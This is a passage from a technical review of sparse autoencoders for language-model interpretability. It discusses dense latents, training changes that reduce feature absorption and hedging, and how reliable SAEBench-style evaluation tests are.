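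| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in ten directions that barely affect the next-token scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses most start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
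| Principal-component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Usually one pair per layer |

Position is a plausible dense feature because it is relevant to almost every prediction. Predicting a full stop, for example, depends on how long the sentence already is. To test whether latents track position, Sun and colleagues projected the activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each latent's decoder direction. They used the projection instead of the latent's output because the output is zero below the threshold. Latents that tracked paragraphs did not respond to extra inserted newlines, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks.

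The model's last step multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions hardly affect these scores, although the activation often has a large component along them. A random direction would have about 0.07 of its length in the ten weakest directions. Only 0.4 percent of the latents on layer 25 had more than 0.2 of their length there, but three quarters of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40 percent of all dense latents on the layer. Some of these nullspace latents help control the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly it is spread over the possible next tokens.

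A component with no direct effect on the scores can still change the prediction, because the model first rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose the useful part of an activation has length 3 and the inert part, perpendicular to it, has length 4, so the total length is 5. Rescaling the activation to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the inert part, its length would be 1, so the scores would be 1.67 times as large and the prediction more confident.

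Sun and colleagues found this effect in one opposite pair, latents 13748 and 14325. The pair's activity correlated strongly with the entropy, and removing its direction lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. This is some of the best evidence that a dense latent can reflect a real mechanism, because it includes an intervention and a test of how the intervention works. Other nullspace latents had little effect on entropy, and their role is unknown.

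Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token, whereas the tests for absorption use the first letter of the current token. Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 are dense. The latent for "R" fires on 16 percent of tokens, while a narrower one for "Br" fires on 0.6 percent. Both concern how the next token begins, so the 10 percent threshold for calling a latent dense is only a convention.

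The 21 dense alphabet latents are about 20 percent of the dense latents on layer 25, so there are roughly 105 dense latents in total. They make up less than 1 percent of the dictionary, but each fires on at least 10 percent of tokens, so an average of more than ten fire per token.

The evidence for meaningful-word latents is weaker. The "meaningful word" category predicted many dense latents in early layers with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Sun and colleagues formed the category after finer parts of speech had predicted the latents less well, so the fit is partly a result of how they chose it.

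### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, and their apparent topic differs from one document to the next. Latents 7541 and 2009 on layer 12 form an opposite pair. In one document, 7541 fired on facts about a casino and 2009 fired on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 fired on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a place where the model records which of the current topics is active. They tested this as follows:

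1. Give the model at least 400 tokens of a document and collect the phrases on which each latent of the pair fired.
2. Let the model continue the text normally, then again with the activation steered towards each latent in turn. The steering first removes the pair's direction and then adds twice the latent's usual contribution in that document.
3. Ask a second language model whether each continuation is closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.
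4. Among the continuations whose verdict changed because of steering, count how many changed in the intended direction.

For two of the pairs, 76.5 and 81.5 percent of the changes went the right way. Changes in random directions would give about 50 percent. For the 11 best pairs, the judge called 2 to 5 percent of continuations unclear when it compared them with phrases from the same document, but 53 to 80 percent when the phrases came from other documents.

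The steering results show that these directions influence what the model writes about, but they are weaker evidence that the directions act as a register. A general property such as "main subject rather than background detail" would also take a different form in each document, and Sun and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

Either explanation creates a problem for interpretability scores based on automatic descriptions of latents. When Sun and colleagues gave a model examples of latent 7541 from a single document, the model produced specific descriptions, such as references to a particular book series or band. When the examples came from different documents, it produced vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". A poor score therefore does not show that a dense latent has no function.

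### Real directions, arbitrary latents

Sun and colleagues state that they have explained less than half of the dense latents. Nullspace and alphabet latents alone could account for up to 60 percent of the dense latents on layer 25, so the explained share must be lower in many other layers.

Some latents pass a test without really being explained. A rank correlation of 0.4 with position accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in ranks, so such a latent may mostly track something else. The principal-component class identifies a direction but gives no meaning for it, and Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret its latents. High variance is also expected along a direction that merely summarises many sparse features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of this kind, and nobody has a reliable way to tell them apart from true dense features.

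Even when the features really are dense, an autoencoder may learn the wrong directions for them. Suppose the model stores two independent signed quantities, a and b, along perpendicular directions, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. An autoencoder can represent them with one pair of opposite latents for a and another for b, or with one pair for (a + b)/√2 and another for (a − b)/√2. The second solution reconstructs just as well, and its latents fire as often and as strongly, so neither the error nor the sparsity penalty favours the correct directions.

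This would explain why different starting points give the same subspace but different latents. It may also explain why latents that correlate with the distance from the last full stop tend to correlate with the distance from the last newline, although the two distances are related in ordinary text too. If so, it is safer to interpret the dense subspace as a whole than to interpret its latents individually. For example, a researcher studying position can fit a regression for it within that subspace instead of looking for one latent that represents it.

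Comparing layers supports the claim that the dense subspace is not an accident of one training run. Layers 0 to 4 have similar dense subspaces, and so do layers 10 to 22, even though each layer has its own autoencoder. By contrast, randomly chosen sparse latents from different layers span nearly perpendicular subspaces. Some details vary with training, however. In the early layers, unusually many latents fire just over 5 and 10 percent of the time, which Sun and colleagues attribute to variability between autoencoders.

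### Penalising high frequency

The alternative to interpreting dense latents is to prevent them. JumpReLU training makes this easy because it has an explicit sparsity penalty. Smith and colleagues added a second term to it. If latent i fires on a share pᵢ of tokens, the new penalty has the form

S = Σ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ² / p₀

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second equals the first when a latent's frequency reaches p₀. With p₀ at 0.1, the total penalty is 10 percent larger than the L0 penalty alone for a latent that fires on 1 percent of tokens, and six times as large for one that fires on 50 percent. The first term is kept because a penalty on the squared frequency alone penalizes rare latents too little, and the latents' frequencies then cluster around the average.

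They tested the penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, in autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. It removed most of the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders. Gated autoencoders are an earlier design that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

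The effect of dense latents on measured interpretability depends on how the scores are averaged. The usual average gives every latent equal weight, so a few bad dense latents barely change it. For example, if 16,000 sparse latents each score 0.7 and together fire 40 times per token, while 100 dense latents each score 0.1 and together fire 20 times, the plain average is almost 0.7. Weighting by firing frequency gives 0.5, which better describes the latents someone would see on a typical token.

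The frequency penalty did not clearly improve the plain average score. With frequency weighting, the new autoencoders tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU ones, although Gated autoencoders did best at low L0. For most designs, the weighted score fell as L0 rose, but with the frequency penalty it began to rise again at high L0. Smith and colleagues could not explain this rise.

A better score may not mean better latents. With p₀ at 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 3.0. If fifty latents divide its firings among them, each firing on 1 percent of tokens, their penalties total 0.55. If they all have the same decoder direction, the reconstruction and L0 don't change, so the penalty favors splitting even where the model has one dense feature. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility. A reader of their post objected that it could move the dictionary further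 from the model's features while making it look more interpretable, and they agreed that this was plausible.

Google DeepMind nevertheless used the idea in its next public collection of autoencoders, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The collection includes JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main sparsity penalty pulls L0 towards a target, and a second term penalizes high-frequency latents. An aggressive version of the second penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens.

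McDougall and colleagues do not report how much this reduced reconstruction quality. In the one-billion-parameter model, the remaining latents that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable. Frequency can also distort other comparisons between latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, first compared stable and unstable latents of matched frequency and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable.

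The absence of dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense features, because the penalty would have removed a latent for position or entropy along with any faulty ones. The information may now be spread across many narrower latents, or it may be missing from the reconstruction. To find out which, one can train a probe for a dense quantity, such as position, on the original activation and on the reconstruction. If the probe does equally well on both, the autoencoder has kept the information in another form.

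### A procedure for judging dense latents

Someone with a trained autoencoder can examine its dense latents in this order:

1. Measure each latent's firing frequency over a large sample and plot the histogram. Sun and colleagues used 100 million tokens for the autoencoders they trained themselves. Add up the frequencies above 10 percent and divide by L0, which gives the share of firings that come from dense latents.
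2. Compute the antipodality score of every dense latent. If two latents score above 0.9 with each other and never fire together, treat them as one signed quantity and study the projection of the activation onto their shared direction.
3. Correlate that projection with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop, with the entropy of the model's prediction, and with part of speech. Also compare its direction with the first principal component and with the autoencoder's constant vector, which some dense latents closely resemble.
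4. Replace the activation's component along the direction with a constant and measure how the model's predictions and their entropy change. Do the same for random latents and, ideally, for other directions with similar variance, because removing any high-variance direction may disturb the model.
5. Repeat the first two steps on autoencoders with a different L0, width and random starting point. Compare the subspaces that the dense latents span, since the individual latents may differ between runs.

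The last step helps separate real dense directions from the effects of a poorly chosen L0. If the number of dense latents grows as L0 rises, as it did in GPT-2 small, L0 is probably too high. A direction that stays dense at every reasonable L0 is more likely to come from the model. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, Sun and colleagues found latents aligned with the first principal component at every L0 and width they compared.

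A dense latent that passes the correlation and ablation tests is worth keeping, even if the examples it fires on look meaningless. One that fails them may still represent a real feature that nobody has thought to test for. Deleting it from a trained autoencoder would also damage the reconstruction, because the other latents learned their directions alongside it. Until someone identifies it, it is safer to leave it in the reconstruction and draw no conclusions from its firing.

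## Changing the training to reduce absorption and hedging

No choice of width or L0 removes both absorption and hedging without other damage, so researchers have changed the loss or restricted when latents may fire. The frequency penalty for dense latents is a similar approach.

### Making smaller dictionaries work on their own

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the remedy that other researchers have tested most. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested levels. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as do the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

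x̂_m = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over i ≤ m

and the loss adds up the errors of all the levels:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α·L_aux, summed over the level sizes m

L_aux is the usual auxiliary term for reviving dead latents, and α sets its weight. The encoder runs once per activation, and every level uses the same latent values.

The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the "short" latent belongs to the outer level. As before, the parent and child features occur together on 5 percent of inputs. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on those inputs, the inner level reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the latent fires, the error is 1, because only the child feature is missing. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average inner error.

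With an L1 penalty at both levels, absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.079λ. But it lowers the total loss only if λ is above roughly 0.63, and a penalty that strong would shrink every latent's output by about a third of the feature's strength.

A tight limit on how many latents can fire weakens this protection. If only one latent can fire on "short", the general latent leaves an error of 1 at both levels. An absorbing "short" latent leaves an error of 2 at the inner level and 0 at the outer one, so both choices have a total error of 2. If both latents can fire, the correct pair has a lower total error of 1.

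The nested loss also does nothing to discourage absorption when a parent and child enter at the same level. Every reconstruction then includes either both latents or neither, so the hole is penalized no more than in an ordinary autoencoder. Drawing new level sizes at random for each batch would separate any such pair some of the time. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on a language model, but fixed levels scored slightly better on their benchmarks.

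### What Matryoshka training improved

Bussmann and colleagues ran a toy test with 20 latents in 20 dimensions and a tree of features in which a child fires only with its parent. In an ordinary autoencoder, the parent latents stopped firing when a child was present. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the features with only small overlaps. However, the paper lists a controller, specific to the Matryoshka run, that steered L0 towards the true value of 1.23, so the nested loss may not be the only cause of the improvement.

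The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one latent for female words. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", each of which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had latents for these names, but its general latent for female words still fired on them.

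The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and inner levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. One latent per letter was enough to represent a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three.

The Matryoshka autoencoders also did much better on two tests of whether latents isolate concepts. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier for professions is trained on data in which profession and gender are perfectly correlated. Ablating the gender latents should make it rely on profession alone. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), ablating the latents for one class should lower the accuracy of that class's probe without affecting the others.

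Training with five levels lowered explained variance from 72 to 70 percent and took about 50 percent longer. The drop is expected, since absorption helps an autoencoder reconstruct more with the same number of firings. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK at larger L0 values. The lost variance may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

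This remedy has the strongest support, and the Matryoshka design's high feature-recovery scores on SynthSAEBench are consistent with that evidence. But it doesn't remove every form of absorption, as Grandien and colleagues still found signs of the soft form in image models.

### Balancing absorption against hedging

However, Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner levels are narrow enough to hedge badly. The innermost level on Gemma-2-2B had only 2,048 latents. In the "short" example, the inner level has one latent for two features. If that level were trained alone with tied weights, its best direction would lean 13 degrees from "starts with S" towards "short", lowering the inner error from 0.050 to 0.038.

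Hedging adds a positive amount of the child feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues propose making the two cancel by giving each level its own weight β_m:

L = Σ β_m (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λS_m) + α·L_aux

S_m is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents, and it is zero for BatchTopK. The loss is the original Matryoshka loss if every β_m is 1, and the loss of an ordinary autoencoder if all the inner weights are 0.

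The test used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, a parent and its three children. The parent fired on 25 percent of inputs, and each child fired on 15 percent of those. The inner level contained only the parent's latent.

| Weight of the inner level | Children in the parent latent's encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative amounts | Absorption |
| 0.25 | Almost none | Nearly perfect |
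| Infinite (the inner latent learns only from the inner loss) | Positive amounts | Hedging |

Training started from the correct weights in every case, so the middle row shows that a weight of 0.25 barely disturbs the correct solution, but not that training would reach that solution from a random start.

A single weight worked less well when the children fired at different frequencies. Chanin and colleagues changed the three children to fire on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs and adjusted the weight by hand. The best value, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

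A calculation with one child at a time suggests why. When a single latent has to cover both the parent and a child, its best direction tilts towards the child by 1 degree if the child accompanies the parent 2 percent of the time, by 13 degrees at 20 percent, and by 32 degrees at 50 percent. The pull towards hedging grows with the child's frequency, but full absorption needs the same negative amount of the child in the encoder however rare the child is. A weight that balances the two for one child will therefore be too low for a rarer child and too high for a more common one.

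In a language model, each general feature probably has many children that occur at very different frequencies. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but leave this to future work.

They tried the simpler scheme on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 40 and levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was that of the next level out times a constant multiplier. For example, a multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from innermost to outermost. They trained ten autoencoders for each multiplier, each from a different random starting point.

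A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing than either an ordinary autoencoder or the original Matryoshka loss, while absorption remained low. Higher multipliers did better on SCR. SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same ability, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the disagreement.

The sweep is good evidence that equal weights are not the best choice for most uses. It is only indirect evidence that balancing reduces hedging, because the benchmarks measure how useful the latents are rather than how many features each one mixes. Balancing adds no compute to a Matryoshka run, but finding a good multiplier for another model or width may take several runs.

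### Letting a child fire only with its parent

Matryoshka training makes a hole in a general latent costly. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues instead prevents a specific latent from firing in the general latent's place. It gives each latent either a parent at an earlier level or no parent, and it sets a latent's output to zero whenever its parent is silent:

zᵢ* = zᵢ if the parent of latent i fires, and 0 otherwise

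If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can't fire unless "starts with S" fires too. The loss again sums the reconstruction errors of the nested levels, which pushes the parent to help reconstruct inputs on which its children fire.

Nobody knows in advance which latent belongs under which parent, so the program revises the tree during training. Every few thousand steps, for each parent, it adds up the reconstruction loss on the inputs where that parent fires. It then assigns places for children one at a time, each to the parent with the highest loss per child, counting the child about to be added. If two parents have losses of 90 and 31 and there are four places, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. The program fills these places with dead latents and leaves latents that still fire under their current parents.

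Cao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. The Tree SAE was about as good as the Matryoshka design on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK autoencoders. It was slightly worse than Matryoshka on feature composition. In the same tests, the matching-pursuit design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* had clearly more absorption and splitting than TopK, although its designers meant it for hierarchical features.

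These results would make the Tree SAE attractive if they held on larger models. But Karvonen and colleagues found that spelling-based tests behaved differently on Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small.

The rule itself also allows absorption. It only requires the parent's output to be above zero, so a "starts with S" latent could fire at a hundredth of its normal strength while the "short" latent supplied the rest of the direction. A specific latent can also absorb a feature whose latent is not its parent.

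Cao and colleagues show that a parent latent can fire whenever its child does even if their concepts are unrelated. In one of their autoencoders, a latent for times and weekdays fired weakly whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" did. They therefore also check whether both decoder directions match a linear probe for the child concept. The Tree SAE had more pairs that passed this test than the other designs did, but some pairs in its own tree still failed.

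The main drawback is dead latents, because a latent under a rarely active parent gets little training. In a four-level autoencoder with an L0 of 32, reassigning latents reduced the share of dead latents at the third level from 8 percent to almost none. Both runs applied the auxiliary term at every level. For the main benchmarks, Cao and colleagues applied it only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. The good reconstruction scores and the near-absence of dead latents therefore come from different settings.

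### Penalising overlap between decoder directions

Absorption also makes decoder directions overlap. In the "short" example, the cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder directions rises from 0 to 0.71. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on this overlap to the BatchTopK loss:

γ · (average over i of the highest cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)², for j ≠ i)

The penalty uses each latent's highest cosine similarity, which is with its nearest neighbour, so it does not penalise a latent for pointing away from another. Training can therefore still produce opposite pairs of dense latents.

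Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another at every step would be slow, so the program splits them at random into eight groups and looks for each latent's nearest neighbour only within its group. Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only on every fifth step, with five times the weight. This worked about as well and cut the computation needed for the penalty by about four fifths.

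They tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 20 of two models. The layer 20 results at an L0 of 70 were:

| Model | Autoencoder | Explained variance | Absorption rate | SCR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.148 | 0.103 |
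| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.070 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.022 | 0.191 |

OrtSAE removed more than half of the absorption while lowering explained variance by less than one percentage point. Matryoshka training removed much more absorption but lowered explained variance by three to five points. OrtSAE did not improve sparse probing, but it is a reasonable choice when reconstruction matters a great deal, for example when a researcher wants to run the language model on the reconstructed activations.

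Some of the other evidence for OrtSAE is weaker. Its latents became less similar to their nearest neighbours, but the training directly optimised for that. Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9 percent of its latents resembled no latent in a BatchTopK autoencoder, compared with 1.5 percent for BatchTopK itself. They interpret these latents as new features, but latents with wrong directions would also lack a match.

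The penalty also relies on the correct directions overlapping little. If a language model represents two related concepts with similar directions, the penalty pushes their latents away from the correct directions. It does little to prevent hedging, because a latent that contains part of a missing feature may not overlap with any other latent.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises every pair of decoder directions in a TopK autoencoder instead of only the nearest neighbours. The penalty cannot reach zero when there are more latents than dimensions. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.00042. Random directions average 0.00043, so a random dictionary would score almost as well as the best possible one. The penalty can discourage heavy overlap, but a low value does not show that the directions are correct.

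In another variant, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trains a two-level autoencoder and pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. This was meant to prevent duplicate latents, and it also greatly reduced the number of dead ones.

The penalty would not prevent absorption in the "short" example. The general latent's encoder direction, f₁ − f₂, is already perpendicular to the specific latent's decoder direction, f₁ + f₂. The specific latent's encoder direction, f₂, is also perpendicular to the general latent's decoder direction, f₁. The absorbed pair therefore incurs no penalty, just like the correct pair.

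### Ordinary weight regularisation

Weight decay is a simpler penalty on the weights. It adds the sum of their squares to the loss, which should discourage absorption somewhat. In the "short" example, the correct pair has four directions of length 1, so its squared weights add up to 4. The absorbed pair's total is at least 5.66, even after rescaling each latent to minimize it. The total is larger because the general latent needs a longer encoder direction to turn off, and the specific latent must add a longer vector to the reconstruction.

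Weight decay should do little about hedging, because a direction that mixes two features need not be longer than a correct one. Weight decay also shrinks the outputs of correct latents, so reconstruction gets worse as the penalty gets stronger. This calculation covers only two features, so it doesn't show whether any strength of weight decay would reduce absorption in a language-model autoencoder without making reconstruction unacceptably worse.

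### Keeping the general latents that the model uses

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tries to find a small set of valuable latents and protect them in later training. It starts from a published Matryoshka autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and repeats these steps:

1. For each latent in the innermost reconstruction, multiply its output on a token by the slope of the language model's next-token loss along the latent's decoder direction. The latent's score is the 99th percentile of the size of this product over many tokens.
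2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total score.
3. Copy and freeze the encoder directions of these latents, reset all other weights, and train again.

After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both the sixth and the seventh. The encoder directions of these latents then served as a frozen core in new autoencoders trained at several L0 values.

A frozen encoder direction cannot gain the negative components along specific features that absorption requires. In the main version, the core latents also don't count towards the sparsity limit, so silencing one of them doesn't make room for another latent to fire. A stricter version that counts them showed similar overall trends, so the exemption probably does not explain all of the improvement.

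The new autoencoders matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka ones on several benchmark tests, most clearly on absorption. But at the lowest L0 values, descriptions of the latents became much worse at predicting when those latents fire. Finding the core also takes seven training runs, although each later autoencoder takes no more compute to train than an ordinary Matryoshka one.

To check the selection, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also trained an autoencoder with 197 random directions as its core. Those latents almost stopped firing, while the selected ones stayed in use. The selected directions therefore help reconstruction, but almost any directions taken from a trained autoencoder might do the same. If a selected latent already has a hole, freezing its encoder preserves the hole. A core of 197 latents can also cover only a small share of a language model's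 general concepts.

### An elastic-net penalty against dead latents

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, address dead latents rather than absorption or hedging. They argue that under an L1 penalty the best latent values can change abruptly when the activation changes slightly, which a simple encoder cannot imitate. Their adaptive elastic net replaces the L1 penalty with

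λ₁ Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢ²

The squared term makes the best values change more smoothly. The weight wᵢ depends on how active latent i has recently been compared with the most active latents. With the paper's settings, a latent whose average output is a quarter of that reference level gets a weight of 2. Weights stay between 0.01 and 10, and training begins with equal weights so that new latents have time to develop.

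At an L0 of about 32 on Pythia 70M, dead latents fell from 13.9 percent with TopK to 1.3 percent, and explained variance fell from 76 to 72 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, dead latents fell from 88 to 55 percent, but explained variance fell from 50.5 to 19.9 percent, a very large loss given that more than half of the latents were still dead.

The comparison also favors the elastic net because the TopK autoencoders lacked their usual auxiliary term. The elastic net did not always produce fewer dead latents. At an L0 of about 16 on Pythia 70M, 6.6 percent of its latents were dead, compared with 2.3 percent for TopK.

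Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents to their method penalising highly active ones more strongly. But their formula for wᵢ gives the most active latents the lightest L1 penalty. Only the squared term penalises large outputs more heavily.

They did not measure absorption, and the two parts of the penalty should affect it differently. When both features of the "short" example are present, the squared outputs add up to 2 for both the correct pair and the fully absorbed pair, but only 1.5 if the specific latent takes on half of the parent's direction. The squared term therefore favours partial absorption. The adaptive weights work against absorption, because a general latent is usually more active and therefore penalised less for firing. Which effect is stronger would depend on λ₁, λ₂ and how often the features occur.

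### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka levels | Absorption | Synthetic data and language models | 2 to 5 points of explained variance, about 50% more training time, more hedging |
| Balanced Matryoshka levels | Absorption and hedging | Synthetic data and one language model | Several runs to find the weights, and no single weight suits every feature |
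| Tree SAE | Absorption | Language model, mainly GPT-2 small | More dead latents |
| OrtSAE | Absorption and composition | Two language models | Under 1 point of explained variance at layer 20, may separate features that really overlap |
| Weight decay | Absorption | Calculation for two features | Weaker outputs, with an unknown effect on real autoencoders |
| Attribution-guided distillation | Absorption | One language model | Seven training runs to find the core, less predictable latents at low L0 |
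| Adaptive elastic net | Dead latents | Synthetic data and two language models | 4 to 31 points of explained variance on language models |

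## Checking a finished autoencoder before relying on it

Someone who downloads a trained autoencoder cannot change its loss, width or L0 and has to decide whether its latents are good enough to use. Explained variance helps little with this decision, because hedging and absorption can both raise it. Other tests are more informative, but autoencoders with wrong latents also score well on several of them.

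### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, from Karvonen and colleagues, is the standard collection of tests. Two of its eight tests, sparse probing and feature absorption, measure how well single latents match labelled concepts.

The reconstruction test feeds the autoencoder's output back into the language model and measures how well the model still predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_orig)

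The loss recovered is (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_orig), where H_orig is the model's average prediction loss with the original activations, H_SAE is the loss with the autoencoder's output in their place, and H_zero is the loss with the activations replaced by zeros. If H_orig is 2.5, H_SAE is 2.7 and H_zero is 10, the loss recovered is 7.3 / 7.5, or 97 percent.

Automated interpretability tests how well a language model can predict which texts activate a latent, given a written description of that latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

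RAVEL tests whether a researcher can edit one fact without changing others. The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder, learns which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

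The other three tests switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measure how this affects classifiers. Bussmann and colleagues used both to evaluate Matryoshka training. The unlearning test finds latents that fire more on biology texts than on general ones and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The model should then do worse on questions about hazardous biology but not on other subjects.

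Many of these scores depend strongly on L0, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200. A score for one autoencoder is hard to interpret without scores for others with a similar L0 and width.

### Which tests tracked the correct features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited five of these tests and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. Sae-probes uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, while the original uses five data sets.

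The audit's main experiment used SynthSAEBench, where the correct features are known. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, five designs at seven L0 values each. Chanin compared them with three degraded autoencoders, which had random weights or shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect one built from the 4,096 most common features. Chanin then wrote synthetic versions of the tests, such as probing for whether a given feature is on. The experiment could not include automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

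Two further experiments used Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one, Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder to measure the test's random noise. In the other, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, which leaves the encoder intact but makes every latent add the wrong vector.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference between two scores | Rank correlation with MCC | Score before and after shuffling the decoder |
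|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.012 | 0.48 to 0.87 (1 to 16 latents) | 0.858, 0.857 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.008 | Not tested separately | 0.881, 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Not testable | 0.790, 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | Not testable | 0.697, 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.208, −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | About 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.046, 0.004 |

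Sparse probing came closest to a rank correlation of 1, which would mean that it ranked the autoencoders in the same order as MCC, the score for how well decoder directions match the features. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't separate good autoencoders from mediocre ones at that setting.

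Sparse probing scores were also less closely related to F1, which measures whether latents fire on the right inputs. On single features with 16 latents, the correlation was −0.22. Probing fits its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often doesn't lower the score. A good probing score therefore doesn't show that every firing indicates the concept.

SCR correlated well with MCC when it removed 10 latents, but the correlation was −0.64 when it removed 500. Even with 10 removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is probably because a correct dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so the test also deletes latents for other features. On variants of the synthetic data, the correlation with 10 latents removed ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

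TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1. Chanin also tracked four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B through training. TPP with 50 or more latents removed fell during training in all four, and SCR with 10 latents fell in two. Chanin recommends using neither test.

These findings weaken part of the case for remedies that change training. OrtSAE's SCR advantage over BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B was 0.014, about half the smallest difference that a single pair of scores can reliably show. Chanin and colleagues chose their Matryoshka weights partly by TPP, and the audit may explain why SCR and TPP favoured different weights. The evidence on absorption is unaffected, since Chanin did not audit that test.

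Even the better tests do not reliably detect small differences between autoencoders. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each starting point.

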